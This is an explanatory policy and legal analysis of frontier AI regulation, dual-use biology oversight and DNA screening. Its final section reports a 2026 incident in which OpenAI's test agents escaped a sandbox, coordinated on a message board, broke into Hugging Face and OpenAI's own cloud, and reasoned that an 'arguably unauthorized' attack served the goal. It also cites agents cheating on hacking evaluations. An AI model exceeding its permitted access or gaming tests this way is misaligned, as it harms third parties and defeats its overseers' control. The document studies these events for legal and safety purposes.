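Training compute works as a proxy only while training methods stay the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The post adds that, according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. SB 53 also counts that stage, but because the figures already include it, counting it would not push these models over 10^26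 operations.

These figures come from one company, and others may use more compute. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models used more. But nearly all of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier *models*. For a Claude model below the threshold, the law doesn't require a published risk assessment, a summary of internal use or an incident report, even if the model is among the most capable in the world. It only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. The whistleblower protections are an exception, because they cover risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds.

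The gap will widen if methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. To keep covering models of that ability, the threshold would have to fall as fast. SB 1047 would have let an agency update the definition by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

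A second gap appears when one company builds on another's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 6 × 10^25 more. The resulting model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading neither company is a frontier developer.

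The law does not cover specialised models, whatever their size. This addresses Wang and colleagues' concern about regulating a harmless climate model, but it also exempts a dangerous model trained only on biological data. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for such biological models of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

### Size, spending and measured capability

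Revenue is easy to check, and a company knows last year's figure before it trains a model. If California applied its duties to every leading model from a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the law would again cover Anthropic's smaller models. But a revenue test would miss a new company that has billions from investors and few sales.

A threshold based on a company's total yearly spending on AI research would cover that company, and a frontier developer would find it harder to stay under than a threshold based on the cost of a single training run. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original RAISE Act applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Requiring both could only reduce the number of models covered, and the cost of a single run falls as methods improve, just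 as the operation count does.

Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but a developer learns the result only after training, when staff may already be using the model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for revising SB 53's definitions, which favour tests that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests do poorly on the first two. Compute does well on both, but it seems harder for outsiders to verify than lawmakers might have hoped. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

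One possible compromise is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, unlike an operation count. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

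Compute therefore looks more useful for picking out companies than for picking out models. A law could cover developers whose revenue or research spending exceeds a threshold and require them to assess all their most capable models. Like the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate large developers as companies, such a law would miss dangerous models from small firms. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

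Lowering the compute threshold is simpler, but it brings in more companies. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the EU uses for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. The investor David Sacks, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point, because any fixed threshold will cover more startups as compute gets cheaper. A revenue condition would answer much of the objection. Under California's rules, a startup that crossed the compute threshold would owe only a short report and incident notices, which cost little compared with a training run of that size.

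### Federal orders and bills

The White House has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 dealt with cooperation between developers and the government before release, and a White House accord followed in September. Because participation is voluntary, the government cannot penalize a developer that declines to take part. Neither measure is a statute, so a later president can drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

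Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes a much stronger draft under discussion in the Senate, which would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

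*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that no bill text had appeared by mid-September and that senators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

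The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years.

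Supporters of these proposals complain that companies cannot comply with 50 different sets of rules. The conflict is still small for frontier models. New York rewrote its act to match California's SB 53, and a developer can meet both reporting deadlines by using the shorter one. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. A single national law would be simpler, but if Congress overrides the states without replacing their duties, developers will have fewer duties than they do now. Anthropic similarly asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

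### Acting before harm

A power to block models, like any advance rule, relies on predicting harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose what they know, so that later laws can be based on better evidence. This is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, but it also makes the 10^26 gap more serious, because the state is not collecting evidence on some of the models it most needs to understand.

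Anthropic's draft bill shows how much depends on the standard of proof. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that "imminently" risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures but refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk. A higher standard is reasonable because blocking a product is far more drastic than requiring a report, but imminence is very hard to show for a model that nobody outside the company has used. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it.

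The government uses a shutdown power once something has gone wrong, so it can wait for stronger evidence before acting. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

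Fines of that size would matter even to a large developer. But if the company had published the model's weights, or someone had stolen them, a shutdown order would not stop other people from running their copies.

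## Oversight of dangerous biology research and DNA orders

A published laboratory method is as hard to recall as published model weights. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. The dispute over publishing their work involved research rules, publication decisions and export law.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, not from each other. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. He submitted the work to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent a similar paper to *Nature*.

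*Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, and NIH passed it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended that both journals leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request unprecedented in scientific research. The board could only advise. A binding order would have raised the constitutional problem of prior restraint, or censorship before publication.

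The board wanted people with a genuine need, such as flu researchers, to receive the full papers. But one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was able and willing to decide who should get the papers. In February 2012, a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended publishing them in full. The board reversed its position in March, after the researchers revised their papers, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's.

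Enemark (2017) explains in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the evidence on both sides was thin. Supporters said the findings would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but the board's chairman doubted that anyone would spot one in time. Opponents feared terrorists and careless laboratories, but nobody could reliably estimate the probability of harm from either. Experts also disagreed about how the altered virus would behave in people. Anderljung and Hazell's formula, which compares the harm a restriction prevents with the value it destroys, is little help here because all its inputs would be guesses.

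### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no law designed for that, so they turned to export controls, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). An EU regulation listed this type of virus, and sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export. Exporting without a licence was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

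Erasmus went to court anyway. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. A district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and reasoned that *Science* would otherwise have been unlikely to want to publish it. The court also treated creating an airborne virus as a practical goal, and held that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now need a permit too.

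In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding whether the regulation applied. Erasmus had received its licence, so the court held that it had suffered no damage and had no case. This is unsatisfactory for scientists, who can't contest the need for a licence once they have one and risk prison if they publish without one. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that anyone who objects should go to court before applying. His slides on the affair, in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), still listed the legal basis for licensing publications as unclear.

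The control was also easy to get around. A paper in a Dutch journal formally needed no licence, even though people abroad could read it online within minutes, and Fouchier had already described his main result to the audience in Malta. Enemark suggests a middle course in which the government licenses a scientist to send the findings only to selected recipients. That would at least give someone the authority that was missing in 2011, but officials would still have to choose the recipients and trust them to keep the findings secret.

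Nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any rule on the research itself, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. His laboratory had met the safety requirements for the experiment, but those requirements did not determine whether the results should be published. By the time governments considered that question, the paper was finished and they could only censor it or allow its publication, which is a good argument for reviewing such work earlier.

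### Review as a condition of funding

The White House issued a policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the dispute (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). It required review of any project that used one of 15 named agents and toxins in one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A 2014 policy set out what universities had to do, and guidance in 2017 added a review for work that could create pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy merged these rules and lengthened the list of agents.

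Under this system, the researcher first decides whether a project might qualify. A committee at the researcher's institution then assesses the risks and agrees on precautions, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The first step is the weak point because the researcher, who is best placed to notice a problem, also wants to do the experiment.

The federal government relies on funding to control this research because it has few other powers over it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins. A funder can attach conditions to a grant without waiting for Congress, and those conditions can apply abroad. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had to follow American rules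 because it took American money, but a privately funded laboratory in Boston did not have to follow them.

Lists are fairly simple to apply, but they miss organisms that nobody thought to include. Broader descriptions of risk can cover those organisms, but they can be hard to apply consistently. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2024 meeting where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and others discussed the 2024 policy. The paper found the policy's terms so vague that two institutions could apply the same rule in opposite ways. One participant said that the staff responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also worried that research would move to places with weaker rules. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

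### The July 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which drops the list of agents. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

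- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species it infects
- making a population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

If research *could* have one of these results, an agency may fund it only after a new independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern, or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the policy's first principle is to recognise that some research is too risky to pursue.

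Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly be ineligible for NIH funding today. Its success surprised his team, and the policy also covers unexpected results. A researcher whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function work must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

Every applicant must state in writing whether a project falls into either gain-of-function category, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those who say it does not. After a violation, a researcher or a whole institution can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit.

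These penalties extend the policy somewhat beyond federal grants. A university that takes any federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, including privately funded projects, and report the risky ones every year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute.

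Whether the policy is fair to researchers depends on guidance that agencies have until January 2027 to issue. Banned work is separated from permitted work by the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and a "potential" one, and experts could easily disagree about which applies. Failing to recognise that a project has become dangerous can also lead to penalties. The policy sets no procedure for appealing against the independent body's recommendation. A cautious university may refuse any work near the line between banned and permitted research, including some vaccine research that the policy is meant to allow.

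### The exemption for computer models

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, even when the research develops software that can design new biological agents. If a scientist uses an AI model to design a virus and then proposes to make it, the ordinary rules apply to making it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

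There is a decent argument for waiting to apply controls until someone tries to physically make an AI-generated design. The Congressional Research Service notes that no one knows whether a design works until someone makes and tests it, and that many may not work. A ban on the software would also stop drug and vaccine research that uses the same tools.

The person who trains the model and the person who makes the virus may be different people. A federally funded laboratory can train a biological model and publish its weights, and someone with no federal grant can download them. The policy then restricts neither the laboratory nor the person who downloads the weights. California's SB 53 does not apply either, because it covers only general-purpose models.

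The companies that run general-purpose chatbots can at least refuse requests, though their refusals are imperfect. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not say that the scientists meant any harm.

### Restricting pathogen data

Another approach is to control the data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with stricter limits on access at each successive level.

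| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed accounts, with logs |
| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure facility |
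| 4 | Enhanced variants of viruses that could cause a pandemic | Advance screening of users, in a secure facility |

In the secure facilities, researchers would bring in their own software to analyze the data and take away only results that staff had checked. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to be kept there.

The evidence that this would work is early but fairly encouraging. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, its predictions about them improved. This supports the claim that the data matter, but it also means that leaving data out protects an open-weight model only while the data are hard to get. Much of the existing data is already public, so the proposal covers only new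 data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, and that the proposal's levels would need revising if models can infer the dangerous traits from harmless-looking data.

The proposal avoids several faults of the research policies. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write specific rules for all scientists, regardless of who funds them. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when sharing the data quickly saves lives. The proposal depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since people can download openly posted data from any country.

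### Dual-use research in preprints

Much sensitive information appears in papers, and papers now often reach the public before journal editors read them. In 2011 the American advisory board had time to object because *Science* sent the manuscript to NIH. A scientist who posts a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, may skip that referral. The July 2026 policy only suggests that journals consider extra review.

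Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much of this material is publicly available. They collected 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from American and international control lists. That left 2,361 papers. They gave the 1,000 most recent to an AI model, GPT-4.1, which scored each paper three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. They flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

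The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, all of which had already matched a keyword. If the rate were the same in the other 1,361 matching papers, about 550 would qualify in total, or roughly 1 per cent of the whole collection. The model gave very low scores to 500 randomly chosen biology papers without the keywords, so it can tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones. It was much less reliable on finer judgments. On a standard measure of agreement between repeated runs, none of the 17 criteria scored high enough for firm conclusions, and only eight scored high enough for exploratory work. Sharma and colleagues also did not check the model's scores against human experts on a large scale.

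The study measures how often abstracts mention sensitive subjects, which is very different from measuring danger. It is better evidence that automated screening is cheap enough to help human reviewers decide what to read first. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that journals publish abstracts openly and give detailed methods only to verified researchers. This is close to what the advisory board wanted in 2011, and someone would again have to decide who qualifies.

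### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to turn a design into a living virus usually needs DNA, and many laboratories buy it from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This screening is a control at the use stage, and it works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any.

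Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. In April 2024 the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. Trump's order of May 2025 also told agencies to revise or replace that framework.

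The new version came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for mandatory screening, describes the main changes. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for themselves, but NIST will test them by trying to get dangerous orders through.

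The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. The penalties resemble those in the July research policy. They include up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers may well screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. This is a serious weakness in a measure against terrorism, since terrorists are unlikely to rely on federal grants.

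王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further criticisms that biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a determined buyer could still evade checks on individual orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves existing benchtop machines in use, and doesn't address ways of altering pathogens without new DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry out its role.

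AI may also weaken screening. Software that looks for similarity to known threats can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them, and the Congressional Research Service cites NIST's view that current tools might not detect some AI-designed sequences. The November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of the models that design the sequences. NIST, which depends on yearly funding, is therefore responsible for keeping the software up to date.

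Universal screening would require a statute, and it has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed in June by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies would benefit from a safeguard that other firms operate. The DNA companies would have to do the screening themselves, but a common rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulator.

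The Senate and House each have a bipartisan bill on the subject, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill that would cover every supplier selling to American or foreign customers and require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. It is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

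## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Federally funded biologists must now stop work that unexpectedly turns dangerous, but no American law puts a similar duty on companies testing AI models.

### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had a public version, and the other was a research model that the company never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI turned off safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

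Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents working on these tasks found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to look for them, though no person had told them to do so.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the agents' behaviour, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board the agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

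The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
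| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

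The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. It replaced the affected credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

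OpenAI (2026) reported that, in smaller breaches during the same incident, its models used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models also broke into OpenAI itself, gaining administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI therefore had some reason of its own to contain them, whatever the law required.

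### Agents on government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the company confirmed the agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to the SEC's data.

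Five days later the research group Transluce published evidence of two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one attempt to get around its filters. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". This points to OpenAI but doesn't prove its involvement, because the sender can choose the tag. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

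The second target was Library and Archives Canada, where agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble activity they have linked to the company. They found no case in which agents obtained non-public information.

These incidents did little damage, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond hacking tests. The agents on the education site appear to have been answering a benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying, so a rule that covered only tests of hacking ability would not have applied to them.

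### No customer, release or outside user

OpenAI had not released or sold access to the research model that drove the break-in, so rules on distribution did not apply to it. The company offered GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but conditions on the public version would not have covered an internal copy with its safeguards turned off. Rules on use normally bind customers, but only OpenAI's own staff were running the models. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but its duty to report incidents was too narrow to cover a break-in that injured nobody.

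Safeguards on hosted models hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it asked defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance. Still, the blocked requests are an example of the wrongful refusals that count against a safeguard in Anderljung and Hazell's formula.

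Liability law is broader than either set of rules, because it can apply to harm between strangers who have no contract.

### Hacking law and intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally or knowingly access computers without authorisation. OpenAI intended its agents to hack software inside the test, but there is no public evidence that it intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

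The agents' written reasoning looks more like intent. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would have strong evidence against the employee and perhaps against the employer, since American law can hold a company responsible for crimes that staff commit in the course of their work. But a model is not a legal person, so a court has no guilty employee whose intent it could attribute to OpenAI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might act in a way that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

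The statute also lets some victims sue for compensation, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. It is therefore poorly suited to a case against a company that was careless in building or containing an agent. The case would be stronger if managers had known that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and had let them continue. OpenAI says it linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July and began containing them that day.

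On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. According to Liu, LASST wants no money and is asking for an order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court may first have to decide whether an advocacy group can sue over a break-in at another organization. If LASST won, the order would set a rule in advance for one developer, because another break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court.

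### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. OpenAI also had several warnings, which lessens the usual difficulty with AI that nobody could have foreseen the particular error. A team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert traced it to the hacking test. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

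Learned Hand's formula shows how much the warnings matter. Suppose that pausing the tests until staff understood what the agents were doing would have cost $200,000, and that a break-in would cost other companies $5 million. Under the formula, failing to pause was careless if the chance of a break-in was above 4 per cent. That might have seemed far too high an estimate in April, but it looks low for 7 July, by which time agents had reached the internet at least once and taken over an internal service.

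OpenAI could reasonably reply that it blocked the weaknesses it had found before it restarted the tests, and that the agents then used one nobody knew about. The company also says the people in charge of the security response did not understand the significance of the message board. But a court judges a company roughly by what its staff collectively knew, so poor internal communication is a weak excuse.

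A claimant could also ask about monitoring. The technical report concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have recognised the agents' conduct as unsafe. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than proving carelessness. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged property. Hugging Face's known costs, such as staff time and outside investigators, look mostly financial. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face should have fixed the flaws in its own systems, and that users should not have left credentials exposed online. Those precautions might have cost little, but only OpenAI knew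 that the test was running and could stop it.

A victim also has to want to sue. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its hacking-capable models. Firms that expect to keep working together may settle privately, which would set no precedent for anyone else.

Future defendants will have more trouble claiming surprise. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated at least occasionally on hacking evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs. The security company Xbow also revealed that, seven months earlier, one of its agents had broken into a system and stolen credentials during a lab test in which the guardrails were accidentally left off.

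### Product liability and dangerous activities

Product liability normally requires a sale or some other distribution. Nobody had bought the research model, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test were not the ones OpenAI sold. The obvious claim against OpenAI is that it tested the models carelessly. A carmaker would face the same kind of claim if its prototype hit a pedestrian during a test drive.

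Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). An earlier bill that Hawley sponsored with the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle a dispute about whether software counts as a product. But classifying a model as a product doesn't mean it has been sold, so a law meant to cover testing would have to include it explicitly.

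Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a sale. Courts developed it for activities such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies it to an uncommon activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Running thousands of hacking agents with their safeguards off is uncommon, and the July incident suggests that reasonable care may not contain them. But the rule requires a risk of physical harm, and the agents took data and credentials. A claimant would have a much stronger argument if agents had shut down a hospital.

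### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley chairs the Senate homeland security subcommittee that heard Painter's testimony. He summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing.

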